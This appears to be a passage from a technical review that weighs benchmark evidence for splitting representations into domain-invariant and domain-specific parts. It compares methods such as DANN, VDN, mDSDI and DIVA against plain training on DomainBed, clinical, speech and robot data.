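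From house numbers to handwritten digits, the full system scores 12.1 points higher than DANN, and 9.8 of those points remain without the difference loss. Most of the gain must therefore come from the private encoders and the decoder, or from their interaction with the other losses. For drawn digits and traffic signs, the system without the difference loss scores about a point below DANN, so the additional networks help there only in combination with that loss.

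Bousmalis and colleagues also replaced their reconstruction loss, which ignores a constant shift in brightness, with ordinary squared error. Accuracy fell by 0.9 to 3.3 points, about as much as when they removed the difference loss, which encourages the model to separate the codes.

The full system was never tested without a reconstruction loss. If the loss were removed, the private codes could stay empty and the model would essentially be DANN, so the DANN row is a fair substitute for the missing experiment. A more serious omission is a version that reconstructs the image from a single undivided code. If that version matched the full system, the gain would come from the decoder rather than from splitting the code. These experiments don't test transfer to unseen domains, because every version was trained on unlabelled images from the target domain.

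### Building up VDN on drawings and photographs

Wang and colleagues did test on unseen domains, training the Variational Disentanglement Network on three of the four styles in PACS and testing it on the fourth. They then added the network's components one at a time. The table gives the average over the four styles and the results for sketches and photographs.

| Version | Average | Sketches | Photographs |
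| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain training | 79.5% | 70.3% | 95.5% |
| Prior matching only | 80.2% | 71.8% | 93.5% |
| Reconstruction and recombination only | 81.9% | 75.2% | 94.3% |
| Both | 82.8% | 77.6% | 93.8% |
| Both, with recombined images as training data | 84.5% | 82.7% | 94.0% |
| The same, with Fourier augmentation | 85.4% | 82.8% | 94.6% |

Prior matching makes the distribution of shared codes resemble a fixed distribution and involves no domain code. Alone, it adds 0.7 points to the reported baseline average of 79.5%, but only 0.5 points if the baseline is recalculated from its four published accuracies, which average 79.7%. Reconstruction and recombination add more, together bringing the average to 82.8%.

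Training the label predictor on the recombined images as well adds a further 1.7 points on average and 5.1 on the sketches. This gain depends most directly on the split, because an undivided code could not produce these images, although other ways of changing an image's style might work equally well.

Fourier augmentation, which mixes the frequency content of different images, adds a further 0.9 points and does not need a split. The table has no row for plain training with Fourier augmentation, so it does not show how much of the final 85.4% this technique could achieve alone.

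The gains are also uneven, with more than half of the total improvement coming from sketches. On photographs, every version that includes any VDN component is less accurate than plain training. Wang and colleagues suggest that sketches contain little style, since swapping the domain codes of two sketches barely changes the decoded images. If so, VDN's advantage may shrink when the unseen domain has a rich style.

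When Wang and colleagues replaced their prior matching with a standard KL penalty on their large shared code, the average fell to 78.2%, below plain training. But they ran this test without a reconstruction loss, and a KL penalty balanced only by the label loss pushes the encoder to discard detail. The result is evidence against adding the penalty alone to a large network, but it does not show that a full VAE such as DIVA would fail on these images.

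The choice of reconstruction loss mattered here too: comparing images by the features of a pretrained network gave 81.9%, and comparing their pixels gave 81.0%. The pretrained features bring in knowledge from outside the three training styles, so part of the reconstruction term's contribution may come from that network. As with Domain Separation Networks, no version keeps the decoder while merging the two codes into one, so the ablation measures the combined value of the decoder, discriminator and domain code.

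## Benchmark accuracy against invariant features and plain training

Researchers cannot tell from an ablation whether to use a system instead of a simpler method, such as plain training or an invariant-feature method like DANN. On published benchmarks, the lead of split methods over these simpler methods ranges from zero to more than 15 points. Most of that range comes from the choice of baseline and how each study tuned its models.

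### Domain Separation Networks on four transfers

Bousmalis and colleagues trained the same small convolutional networks in several ways on each of their four pairs of domains. The table gives accuracy on the target domain. Plain training uses only labelled source images, and the last row shows the accuracy from training on labelled target images.

| Training | Handwritten digits to digits on photographs | Drawn digits to house numbers | House numbers to handwritten digits | Drawn to photographed traffic signs |
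| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain training | 56.6% | 86.7% | 59.2% | 85.1% |
| MMD | 76.9% | 88.0% | 71.1% | 91.1% |
| Split with MMD | 80.5% | 88.5% | 72.2% | 92.6% |
| DANN | 77.4% | 90.3% | 70.7% | 92.9% |
| Split with DANN | 83.2% | 91.2% | 82.7% | 93.1% |
| Target labels | 98.7% | 92.4% | 99.5% | 99.8% |

Adapting to the target improves accuracy more here than splitting the representation does. Averaged over the four pairs, DANN scores 10.9 points higher than plain training, and adding the split to DANN gains another 4.7 points. With MMD as the similarity loss, the split adds only 1.7 points.

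Most of the difference between those two gains comes from one pair, house numbers to handwritten digits, where the split raises DANN's accuracy by 12.0 points and MMD's by only 1.1. If moving private details out of the shared code caused the gain, the benefit should appear with either similarity loss. The 12 points may instead come from a lucky interaction between DANN and the decoder, or from a weak DANN run.

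The results are reported without any spread over runs, but two sets of DANN figures give a rough substitute. Bousmalis and colleagues reran DANN and also printed the figures that Ganin and colleagues had published for it. The two sets differ by 0.8, 0.7, 3.1 and 4.3 points, in the order of the columns. The 0.2-point lead on traffic signs is too small to be meaningful when the two DANN figures for that task differ by 4.3 points. The 0.9-point lead on house numbers shrinks to 0.2 against the published DANN figure. The 5.8-point gain on digits over photographs is the most convincing of the four.

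The absolute accuracies are also optimistic, because Bousmalis and colleagues tuned on labelled target images, 1,000 for each digit pair and 1,280 for the traffic signs. They had tried reverse validation, which needs no target labels because it trains a second classifier on the target's predicted labels and tests it on the source, but its scores did not always agree with test accuracy. The ranking is fair because they tuned every method on the same labelled images, but someone without target labels should expect lower accuracy from all the methods.

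A fifth test used 11 objects, with computer-rendered images as the source and real photographs as the target. The network had to name the object and estimate its orientation. DANN named the object correctly in 99.9% of images, and the split version did so in all of them. The split reduced the average orientation error only slightly, from 56.6° with DANN to 53.3°, whereas a network trained on labelled target images had an error of 6.5°.

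### iMSDA and its entropy loss

Kong and colleagues tested iMSDA on PACS and Office-Home, using each dataset's four styles in turn as the unlabelled target. They used image networks with 18 layers (ResNet-18) for PACS and 50 layers (ResNet-50) for Office-Home. Such networks usually start from weights learned on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

| Method | PACS, ResNet-18 | Office-Home, ResNet-50 |
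| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain training | 76.6% | 68.8% |
| DANN | 81.5% | 69.4% |
| Best other method | 91.3% | 74.1% |
| iMSDA | 93.5% | 76.2% |

iMSDA beats DANN by 12.0 and 6.8 points, and the best other method by about 2 on both data sets. Its results for single styles vary by 0.1 to 0.9 points between runs.

Most of the baseline figures are copied from earlier papers, so a lead of 2 points over one of them is weak evidence. When Kong and colleagues trained their own network with the label loss alone, it reached 82.1% on PACS, which is 5.5 points above the copied figure for plain training and slightly above the copied figure for DANN. On Office-Home, their network scored 1.6 points below the copied figure for plain training.

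The gains from the separate loss terms are more informative, because they come from one code base:

| Loss terms | PACS | Office-Home |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Label loss only | 82.1% | 67.2% |
| Label and entropy loss | 92.0% | 75.8% |
| Label, entropy, reconstruction and KL loss | 93.5% | 76.2% |

The entropy loss, which doesn't need a split representation, accounts for 87% of the improvement on PACS and 95% on Office-Home. The reconstruction and KL terms add 1.5 points on PACS and 0.4 on Office-Home. Even without them, the model beats the best other method on both data sets.

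Even the 1.5-point gain on PACS depends on choosing a good size for the style code. With eight numbers in the code instead of four, the full model scored 92.1%, with a spread of 2.1 points, no better than the model without the reconstruction and KL terms. Kong and colleagues' tables do not include DANN with the same entropy loss, a comparison they would need to show that the split matters.

### DomainBed and the choice of the final model

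Domain generalization methods have no target images for an entropy loss or for tuning, and the lack of tuning data was a serious problem throughout the literature. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, pointed out that many papers used different networks and data, and either did not report how they chose their settings or may have chosen them on the test domain.

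Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz responded with DomainBed, a shared code base with seven image data sets. Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST contain handwritten digits. The others are PACS, Office-Home, VLCS (four photograph collections with five shared classes), Terra Incognita (wild animals photographed by cameras at four locations) and DomainNet (almost 600,000 images of 345 classes in six styles). For each method and each held-out domain, DomainBed trains 20 models with randomly drawn settings and applies a fixed rule to choose one. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated the entire procedure three times, including the random search, so that their error bars reflect luck in tuning as well as in initial weights. They trained 45,900 networks in total.

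They compared three rules for choosing the final model:

- *Training-domain validation* sets aside 20% of the images of every training domain and picks the model with the highest accuracy on them.
- *Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation* trains a model for every training domain, leaving that domain out and testing on it. It picks the settings with the best average and then retrains on all the training domains.
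- *Test-domain validation*, also called the *oracle*, picks the model with the highest accuracy on some labelled images from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not accept it as a valid benchmark, but it shows how much better choices could improve a method. They limit it to the 20 models in the search and do not allow it to stop training early.

The table gives accuracy averaged over the seven data sets.

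| Rule | Plain training | CORAL | MMD | DANN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training-domain validation | 67.0% | 67.2% | 66.8% | 66.4% |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.8% | 63.9% | 64.7% | 61.2% |
| Test-domain validation | 68.9% | 69.1% | 69.4% | 68.2% |

Under any one model-selection rule, no method beat plain training by more than one point, and DANN scored below it every time. Switching rules changed plain training's accuracy by up to 5.1 points. Much of that difference comes from Colored MNIST, but in other papers too, the selection rule can affect accuracy more than the choice of method.

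Plain training also beat the best published results on several benchmarks, for example 85.7% against 84.5% on PACS. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this to a larger network, strong data augmentation (random changes to the training images), careful tuning and, for the digit benchmarks, more data. They add that this does not refute earlier work, since competing methods might improve with the same techniques.

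None of the nine methods in DomainBed's first release splits the representation into domain-invariant and domain-specific parts, so its results test invariant-feature methods directly but are only indirect evidence about split models. They do show that a published lead over an older version of plain training is weak evidence that a method improves on plain training.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared DIVA's published average of 97.2% on the rotated digits with 98.0% for their own plain training. Plain training was more accurate at the two ends of the range, 0° (95.6% against 93.5%) and 75° (96.7% against 93.0%). DIVA was ahead by 0.1 to 0.3 points at the angles in between.

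DomainBed, however, divides all 70,000 MNIST digits among the six angles, giving each angle nearly 12,000 digits of its own, instead of repeating the same 1,000 digits at every angle. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz regard repeating digits across training and test angles as a leak of test data. Because the data differ, the comparison cannot show whether DIVA beats plain training on equal data, but it does suggest that more data can raise accuracy at 0° and 75°, as the three codes were supposed to do. On DomainBed's version of the digits, all nine methods scored between 97.9% and 98.1%, too narrow a range to show any difference between them.

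### Split methods under DomainBed's rules

Bui and colleagues tested mDSDI, whose label predictor uses both the invariant and the domain code, on all seven data sets. They chose models by training-domain validation, used ResNet-50 for the photographs and drawings and a small convolutional network for the digits, and ran three random seeds. Average accuracy was 67.9% for mDSDI, 67.5% for CORAL, 66.6% for plain training and 66.1% for DANN.

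mDSDI beats plain training by 1.3 points on average. It leads by 2.7 points on Office-Home, 2.0 on Terra Incognita, 1.9 on DomainNet and 1.5 on VLCS, and by smaller margins on PACS and Colored MNIST. The two are equal on Rotated MNIST. The lead on Terra Incognita is not reliable, because the results there vary by 1.4 points for mDSDI and 1.8 for plain training.

mDSDI's average accuracy is only 0.4 points higher than that of CORAL, a much simpler method. Both score 86.2% on PACS. The clearest difference is on DomainNet, where mDSDI scores 42.8% and CORAL 41.5%, each with a spread of 0.1 points. Bui and colleagues describe the best average as statistically significant at the 5% level. That may be right for the seven data sets together, but the average for plain training also differs by 0.4 points between DomainBed's first release (67.0%) and their own table (66.6%).

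Zhang and colleagues tested DDG with DomainBed's code and its search over 20 settings, but they used the test domain to choose the final model and repeated the experiment only twice. With ResNet-50, DDG reached 88.9% on PACS, against 87.2% for plain training. On VLCS it reached 80.0%, against 77.8% for plain training and 80.2% for C-DANN, a version of DANN that aligns the features of each class separately. On the rotated digits, with a small network, DDG scored 98.4% and plain training 98.1%. Adding recombined images to the training data raised DDG's accuracy to 89.3% on PACS and 80.7% on VLCS, but did not change it on the digits.

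DDG reaches 88.9% on PACS and mDSDI reaches 86.2%, but this gap does not establish that DDG is the better method, because model selection also affects accuracy. In DomainBed, selecting models on the test domain was enough to raise plain training on PACS from 85.7% to 87.1%. Compared with the plain training in their own tables, DDG gains 1.7 points and mDSDI gains 0.7.

In *Leveraging sparse and shared feature activations for disentangled representation learning*, Fumero, Wenzel and colleagues (2023) train one shared network without a domain code or a reconstruction loss. They draw many small classification tasks from the training data, each with a random subset of the classes, and fit a separate linear classifier for each task on top of the network. One penalty makes each classifier use few features, and another encourages different tasks to reuse the same ones. The network can therefore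 keep a feature that matters for only some tasks without interfering with the others.

Fumero and colleagues compare methods in a way worth copying. They take the features of each rival network, discard its classifier, and fit the same kind of linear classifier on the same class-balanced training images, so any remaining difference comes from the features. They report strong generalization on six real benchmarks with distribution shift. They also concede that on real data they cannot measure whether the factors are separate, that a single true set of factors may not exist, and that the assumptions of their recovery theorem probably do not hold.

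### The Variational Disentanglement Network on three benchmarks

In their main tests, Wang and colleagues trained VDN with the network and procedure that earlier papers had used for each data set, rather than following DomainBed. They reported accuracy at the end of training.

The four collections in Digits-DG are handwritten digits, handwritten digits on photographs, house numbers and synthetic digits. Averaged over three runs with a small convolutional network, accuracy was 81.6% for VDN, 81.5% for FACT and 73.7% for plain training. VDN takes its Fourier augmentation from FACT, which does not split the representation. VDN's 0.1-point lead over FACT is a rounding effect, since each method's four published accuracies add up to 326.2, an average of 81.55%. VDN does better on the digits on photographs and the house numbers, and FACT does better on the other two.

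On PACS with ResNet-18, VDN reached 85.4% over five runs, against 84.5% for FACT, the best other method, and 79.5% for plain training. On mini-DomainNet, a subset of DomainNet with about 140,000 images in four styles, VDN reached 55.6% over three runs with ResNet-18, against 53.9% for the best other method and 53.1% for plain training. Wang and colleagues give no spread for these three averages, so VDN's leads on the two datasets are hard to judge.

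On PACS with ResNet-50, Wang and colleagues report 87.9% accuracy for VDN and 83.0% for plain training, with standard errors of 0.3 to 0.7 points per style for VDN. This 4.9-point lead looks like the strongest result for a split method in domain generalization. However, the baselines come from the published version of the DomainBed paper, and 83.0% is unusually low for plain training with this network. DomainBed's first release gives 85.7% with training-domain validation and 83.3% with leave-one-domain-out cross-validation, so Wang and colleagues probably copied the leave-one-domain-out results.

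Wang and colleagues did not use that rule for VDN. They searched on PACS for loss weights that improved generalization. If they measured generalization on the held-out styles, the fair comparison is with plain training's 87.1% under the oracle rule, and VDN's lead would be 0.8 points.

On sketches, plain training with ResNet-50 scores 74.8% in the table of Wang and colleagues, 79.1% in DomainBed with training-domain validation, and 80.4% in the table of Zhang and colleagues with the oracle. VDN scores 85.6%, higher than all three, so its gain is probably real, but the gain is 10.8, 6.5 or 5.2 points depending on which baseline is used.

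### Gains by type of baseline

The next table shows each split method's lead, in percentage points, in its own study's published averages. The fourth column lists the invariant-feature method. MMD-AAE combines an autoencoder with MMD, and MASF aligns the features of each class across domains.

| Split method and test | Network | Lead over plain training | Lead over an invariant-feature method | Lead over the best other method |
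| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Domain Separation Networks, four pairs | Small convolutional | 15.7 | 4.7 (DANN) | 4.7 |
| iMSDA, PACS | ResNet-18 | 16.9 | 12.0 (DANN) | 2.2 |
| iMSDA, Office-Home | ResNet-50 | 7.4 | 6.8 (DANN) | 2.1 |
| VDN, Digits-DG | Small convolutional | 7.9 | 7.0 (MMD-AAE) | 0.1 |
| VDN, PACS | ResNet-18 | 5.9 | 4.4 (MASF) | 0.9 |
| VDN, PACS | ResNet-50 | 4.9 | 4.7 (MMD) | 4.2 |
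| VDN, mini-DomainNet | ResNet-18 | 2.4 | 2.0 (MASF) | 1.6 |
| mDSDI, seven data sets | ResNet-50, small convolutional for digits | 1.3 | 0.4 (CORAL) | 0.4 |
| DDG, VLCS | ResNet-50 | 2.2 | −0.2 (C-DANN) | −0.2 |
| DDG, rotated digits | Small convolutional | 0.3 | 0.2 (CORAL) | 0.2 |

The first three rows cover domain adaptation, where every serious method uses the target images and plain training does not. Large leads over plain training are normal there and don't show whether the split helps. In the domain generalization rows, the leads are smallest in papers that ran the baselines with equal tuning, as DDG did, or used results from the same protocol, as mDSDI did.

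### A stronger version of plain training

All of these comparisons treat plain training as a fixed quantity, although it has settings of its own that researchers rarely tune. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2023), in *ERM++*, tuned them. They kept the ordinary average error on the pooled domains as the loss and changed how the network trains:

1. Training continues until accuracy on held-back images from the training domains stops improving. The learning rate then falls to a tenth, twice, and training stops at the third plateau.
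2. The network trains again for the chosen length on all the images, including those held back.
3. Training starts from better pretrained weights, which come from a recipe with stronger data augmentation.
4. For the first few hundred steps only the new classification layer trains, so that its initially random errors do not damage the pretrained features.
5. The final model uses an average of the weights from many points in training.

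None of these steps uses the domain label to compute a loss. The table gives ResNet-50 results on the five DomainBed data sets without digit images.

| Method | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| DANN | 62.6% |
| Plain training | 64.2% |
| CORAL | 64.5% |
| mDSDI | 65.1% |
| CORAL with weight averaging | 67.3% |
| ERM++ | 68.9% |

mDSDI is 0.9 points above plain training here, and ERM++ is 3.8 points above mDSDI. ERM++ wins on four of the five data sets, by 8.0 points on DomainNet and 5.5 on Office-Home, and loses to mDSDI by 1.0 point on VLCS. It also varies little between runs, by at most 0.3 points on any data set.

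This comparison is not a fair test of the split itself, because mDSDI did not get the better starting weights or the longer training. The split might still add something when combined with them, but results for other methods suggest it would add less than it does to plain training. MIRO, which keeps the network's features close to those of the pretrained network, adds 1.7 points to plain training and only 0.5 points to ERM++. CORAL adds 0.3 points to plain training and 0.4 points when both versions average their weights, so a small gain from aligning features can remain when the training method improves.

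Steps 3 to 5 all aim to preserve what the network learned before it saw the benchmark. Teterwak and colleagues argue that the pretraining images often resemble the test domain more than the training domains do. For example, a PACS model trained on drawings and tested on photographs was pretrained on photographs, and may lose accuracy by forgetting what it learned from them. Bousmalis and colleagues raised a related objection in 2016, when they left out a popular data set partly because starting from ImageNet weights amounts to adding another source domain.

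Pretraining changes what a benchmark measures. VDN's gains on PACS came mostly from sketches, the style least like ImageNet. On mini-DomainNet, sketches account for about two thirds of VDN's total gain and real photographs for almost none. Separating domain-invariant from domain-specific factors, or the recombined images that come with it, seems to help most on domains where pretraining helps least.

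### Large pretrained networks

Starting weights matter even more for larger networks. In Teterwak and colleagues' table, plain training of ViT-B, a transformer network, averages 61.1% on the same five data sets, which is worse than with the smaller ResNet-50. Its accuracy on Terra Incognita is 35.3%. With ViT-B, ERM++ starts from weights learned by DINOv2, a method that doesn't use labels, and updates only the attention layers. It averages 78.6%, matching the best methods in the comparison, including one that also updates the network on test images.

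Two ways of fine-tuning ViT-B with the same loss differ by 17.5 points, more than ten times mDSDI's lead over plain training. Part of that difference comes from the different pretrained weights rather than the fine-tuning recipe, but a researcher choosing how to spend effort would reach the same conclusion either way.

The ViT-B comparison contains no split method, so it doesn't show whether a domain code helps a large pretrained network. Such a network has less room to improve, at least on the familiar benchmarks. ERM++ with ViT-B already scores 96.8% on PACS. The domain descriptions that Zhu and colleagues tried on PACS likewise helped a large pretrained model less than a small one.

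### Whether the benchmarks reward invariance

Split and invariant-feature methods are supposed to help when a feature predicts the label in the training domains but misleads in the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that in six of their seven data sets, the domain changes the images but probably not how they relate to labels. For example, a dog is labeled a dog whether it is drawn or photographed. On these data sets, a network that uses every predictive feature is at little risk of being misled, so discarding features is unlikely to improve accuracy much.

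They also question whether the tests are realistic, since someone who needed to classify cartoons would label a few. They propose medical images from different hospitals and driving in different cities as better problems.

The exception is Colored MNIST, in which the link between colour and label reverses in one domain. With training-domain validation, plain training averages 52.0% over the three domains, and none of the other eight methods does better. With the oracle rule, plain training scores 58.5%, DANN 58.3%, MMD 63.4%, and invariant risk minimisation (IRM) 70.2%, which is close to the 75% that shape alone allows.

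IRM's search evidently included models that ignore colour, but the ordinary selection rule did not choose them. When the reversed domain is the test domain, a model that uses colour scores about 85% on held-back training images, while one that uses only shape scores at most 75%. Any rule that prefers the higher score therefore picks the model that is right only 10% of the time in the test domain.

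Defenders of invariance and of the split can fairly argue that DomainBed's average hides the gain on data with a reversed cue. Averaging in six data sets without such a cue, and choosing models by a rule that rewards using the cue, will make almost any method look like plain training. However, the gain appears only when labelled test images are used to choose the model (oracle selection), and a researcher who has such images could also train on them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a domain generalization method is incomplete without its own rule for choosing settings. By that standard, VDN is incomplete, and so is DDG as tested, since it relies on oracle selection.

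Zhang and colleagues also defend DDG by arguing that the worst domain matters more than the average over domains. DDG gains 3.9 points over plain training on the sketches of PACS and loses 0.4 on the photographs, and a hospital or a car maker would care more about cases like the sketches. This is a good argument for reporting each domain separately, but a weaker one for the split, because better pretrained weights or a simple augmentation also raise accuracy on sketches. FACT's augmentation, for example, raises it from 70.3% to 79.2% with ResNet-18.

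The best controlled result for separating domain-invariant from domain-specific factors comes from a data set designed for it. Bui and colleagues coloured the digits red, green or blue in three source domains of 1,000 images each, and orange in the target domain. Within a source domain, all images of a class share a background colour, and each class in the target has a background like the one it had in one of the source domains. The background is therefore domain-specific but still useful for classifying digits in the target.

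On this task, predicting from the invariant code alone gave 65.7% accuracy, with a spread of 4.6 points, and predicting from the domain code alone gave 70.7%. Full mDSDI reached 89.7%, with a spread of 0.8 points. Removing the penalty that separates the two codes lowered accuracy to 81.4%, a drop of about 8 points, which is far larger than on any of the real data sets. Removing the meta-training step lowered it to 80.4%.

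The same method, mDSDI, scores 52.2% on Colored MNIST, no better than the other methods. The designers of both data sets chose in advance whether the domain cue would keep its relationship to the label in the target domain. On natural data sets, where nobody makes that choice, mDSDI beats CORAL by half a point on Office-Home and Terra Incognita and by 1.3 points on DomainNet.

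## Results on medical, cell, speech and robot data

In hospital images, blood samples, noisy speech and robot video, the domains arise from how the data were collected, and nobody knows the true factors behind the data. Researchers can use such data to test whether a model makes fewer errors on a new patient, hospital or camera angle, but they can check the learned codes only indirectly, such as by predicting a label from each one.

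Medical imaging studies usually treat each hospital as a separate domain, but Yoon and colleagues note that some instead use the manufacturer, the scanner or, when patients differ enough from one another, the individual patient.

### Malaria cells from a new patient

*DIVA* includes a test on photographs of single red blood cells from a hospital in Bangladesh. A laboratory stain turns the malaria parasite pink but also colours the rest of the cell, in a shade that varies between patients. The class y is whether the cell contains a parasite, and the domain d is the patient. Ilse and colleagues took the 10 patients with the most images (5,922 cells in total), trained on nine and tested on the tenth, with five runs for each held-out patient.

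They scored the models by ROC AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a random infected cell a higher score than a random healthy one. Here, 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Accuracy would be less informative because the more common class makes up 81% to 90% of each patient's cells.

| Test patient | Plain training | DANN | DIVA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C116P77, stained pink | 90.6 | 90.6 | 93.3 |
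| C59P20, stained pink | 82.8 | 83.2 | 82.1 |
| Average of the other eight | 97.3 | 97.5 | 97.8 |
| Average of all ten | 95.2 | 95.4 | 95.8 |

DIVA beats plain training by 0.55 points on average, and each method's average has a standard error of 1.6. That error mostly reflects differences between patients, which affect all three methods, so a patient-by-patient comparison is fairer. DIVA leads for eight of the ten patients, and the standard error of its average lead is about 0.3. A small real gain is plausible but not established.

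About half of the total gain comes from C116P77, whose cells are nearly the colour of the parasite. The cells of C59P20 are also pink, but DIVA scored lowest of the three methods there, by a margin smaller than the variation between runs. So the split does not reliably help when the stain is unusual.

Ilse and colleagues tuned DIVA on held-back images from the training patients, which was sounder than tuning on labels from a domain like the test domain, as they did for the rotated digits. But because differing class frequencies limit what invariant features can achieve, they also picked patients with similar shares of infected cells, which a hospital cannot do.

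They then tested what DIVA could learn from a patient's unlabeled data. C116P77 was again the test patient, and they varied the data from C59P20, the patient whose stain was most similar.

| Training data from C59P20 | Plain training | DANN | DIVA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Images and labels | 90.6 | 90.6 | 93.3 |
| Images only | Not tested | 72.05 | 79.4 |
| None | 70.0 | 69.2 | 71.9 |

Leaving out this patient lowered every method's score by about 21 points. With unlabelled images, DIVA recovered 7.5 of those points, about a third, which is close to the share it recovered with unlabelled digits at 60°. DANN recovered only 2.9. The 7.4-point gap between the methods is about twice its standard error and comes from a single test patient.

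Ilse and colleagues attribute the gap to DIVA's fuller use of the unlabelled images, including the labels it fills in for them. By this explanation, the gap is due more to the filled-in labels than to the split between domain-invariant and domain-specific factors. Plain training with the model's own predicted labels would have been a useful comparison.

An image decoded from the domain code alone showed the colour of the cell, the residual code gave its shape, and the class code gave the location of the parasite. A small classifier trained on the domain or residual code predicted infection no better than always guessing the more common class, while one trained on the class code did better for all ten patients. Ilse and colleagues report no corresponding test for domain information in the class code on these images.

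### Chest X-rays from a new hospital

*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2021) is a larger clinical benchmark that helps in judging the malaria result. It compared plain training with seven domain generalization methods, using a modified version of DomainBed. None of these methods splits the representation into domain-invariant and domain-specific parts, and the same is true of the methods in DomainBed's first release.

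The training set was about 441,000 chest X-rays from two American collections, and the test set was PadChest, the only one of the four collections from outside the United States. A third American collection was available for choosing the final model, but the table gives ROC AUC on PadChest for models chosen on images from the training hospitals. IGA aligns the training gradients of the different domains, and MLDG holds out a training domain at each step to simulate a new one.

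| Task | Plain training | CORAL | IRM | IGA | MLDG | Trained on PadChest itself |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eight findings | 86.2 | 85.5 | 85.7 | 79.4 | 80.3 | 89.4 |
| Pneumonia only | 71.8 | 75.6 | 71.1 | 63.9 | 60.0 | 84.1 |

On the eight findings, plain training beat all seven methods, and IGA and MLDG trailed by 6 to 7 points. CORAL led by 3.8 points on pneumonia, but plain training's score there varied by 5.3 points between repetitions. When the third American collection was used to choose the model, GroupDRO, which minimises the loss on the worst training domain, led on the eight findings by 1.5 points, so no method was consistently best.

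The hospitals also differed in how common pneumonia was, from 1.3% of images in one collection to 7.4% in another. The malaria subset excluded such differences by design. The difference in prevalence did not determine the results alone, since CORAL aligns features across hospitals and still did best on pneumonia.

The last column shows the results of training on the hospital's own data, a baseline that papers on new methods rarely include. Zhang and colleagues point out that hospitals have this option, and in their tests it beat domain generalization in almost every case. However, PadChest has about 100,000 labelled images, and a small clinic would have far fewer.

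A domain boundary does not always matter. Zhang and colleagues predicted deaths in hospital from the intensive-care records of 30,680 patients, treating regions of the United States as domains. In the South, a model trained on other regions scored 87.9, while one trained on the South scored 85.2. The South was not a new domain in practice, and strengthening the invariance penalties made predictions there worse.

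They then created a harder shift by adding a misleading feature to the same records. The feature was a copy of the label that was wrong for 0%, 10% and 20% of patients in the three training regions but for 90% in the South. The score for plain training fell to 30.5, and the best of the seven methods reached only 40.0, still worse than chance. Choosing the model on data from a region where the copy was wrong half the time raised the score for plain training to 67.8, about four times the gain from the best method.

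Plain training is therefore hard to beat on clinical images, and DIVA's half-point lead on malaria cells does not contradict that. The benchmark does not show whether separating domain-invariant from domain-specific factors would help on X-rays.

### Speech recorded in noise

Speech recognition was one of the earliest practical tests of a split, and the results were more favourable. Meng, Chen and colleagues (2017) adapted a recogniser from clean to noisy speech in *Unsupervised Adaptation with Domain Separation Networks for Robust Speech Recognition*. The recogniser labels each short slice of sound with one of 3,012 *senones*, which are fragments of speech sounds in context. Here y is the senone and d is the domain, either clean or noisy.

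The labelled source data were 8,738 clean sentences. The target data were 8,738 noisy sentences without transcripts, some recorded on buses, in cafés, in pedestrian areas and at street junctions, and the rest simulated. Meng and colleagues used the four losses of Domain Separation Networks, with ordinary squared error as the reconstruction loss. Only the shared encoder and the senone classifier are kept after training, so recognition takes no more computation than before.

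The measure is *word error rate*, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken.

| System | Real recordings | Simulated noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No adaptation | 29.44% | 28.94% |
| Gradient reversal alone | 27.16% | 27.16% |
| Domain Separation Networks | 24.15% | 23.82% |

On real recordings, the split system's error is 3.0 points lower than that of gradient reversal, a relative reduction of 11%. The gain is largest in cafés (4.8 points) and smallest at street junctions (1.7 points).

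Part of this lead comes from tuning. Gradient reversal acted on the fourth hidden layer of the recogniser. Meng and colleagues tested the split system at five layers, with nine weights for the reversed gradient at each. The best of these 45 combinations used the seventh layer. At the fourth layer, the split system's lowest error was 25.75%, so about half of the lead remains. Its average error there over the nine weights was 26.54%, only 0.6 points below that of gradient reversal.

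They also chose the best combination using the same development recordings they report results on, although the data set has a separate test set. Because they added the private encoders and the decoder together, the experiment cannot show which of them helped.

### Robots under visual change

A robot study from September 2026 has better controls and a much larger gain. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, Kim, Kim and colleagues study models that take a camera image and a written instruction and output robot movements. The movement is the label, and the domain is the visual condition, such as the viewpoint, background or lighting. Their method, DILL, learns a shared code for how the task unfolds and a domain code for the visual condition.

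DILL first trains two video encoders without a decoder. Both use a *contrastive loss*, which makes the codes of matched clips similar and those of unmatched clips dissimilar. For a batch of B matched pairs with codes $z_i$ and $z_i^+$,

$$L = -\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}\log\frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_i^+)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{k=1}^{B}\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k^+)/\tau\big)},$$

where sim is the cosine of the angle between two codes and τ sets how sharply the loss separates them. Suppose that a batch has two pairs and τ is 0.5. If a clip has similarity 0.9 with its partner and 0.1 with the other clip, its loss is 0.18. If both similarities are 0.9, the loss is 0.69, the same as for a random guess.

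The choice of pairs determines what each code keeps. The shared code learns from pairs that show the same clip under two visual conditions, so viewpoint information does not help match them. The domain code learns from pairs of different clips under the same condition. Simulation and image editing supply the matched pairs that hospitals lack and that theorems on matched pairs require, but only for changes that researchers know how to generate.

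The separation loss pushes the two codes, joined into one vector, towards a normal distribution with uncorrelated coordinates of variance 1. If training reached that distribution exactly, the codes would be independent, not just orthogonal.

The robot model then trains on demonstrations with three losses, one for imitating the demonstrated movements, one for predicting the shared code of the next few video frames, and one for separating its representation of the current image from the domain code. It chooses movements from the predicted code and the current representation. The deployed robot does not use the two video encoders.

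Kim and colleagues tested the method in a simulation that tied one group of tasks to views from the left and another to views from the right, then swapped the views. The base model never completed the requested task, and in 73% of trials it instead did the kind of task it had previously seen from that side. Predicting future codes from an ordinary video encoder also gave no successes. Predicting the shared code raised success to 44%, and separating the current representation from the domain code raised it to 58%.

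They also measured success under the visual changes in LIBERO-Plus, a public benchmark, without training on any of its altered images. OpenVLA-OFT is the strongest competing model.

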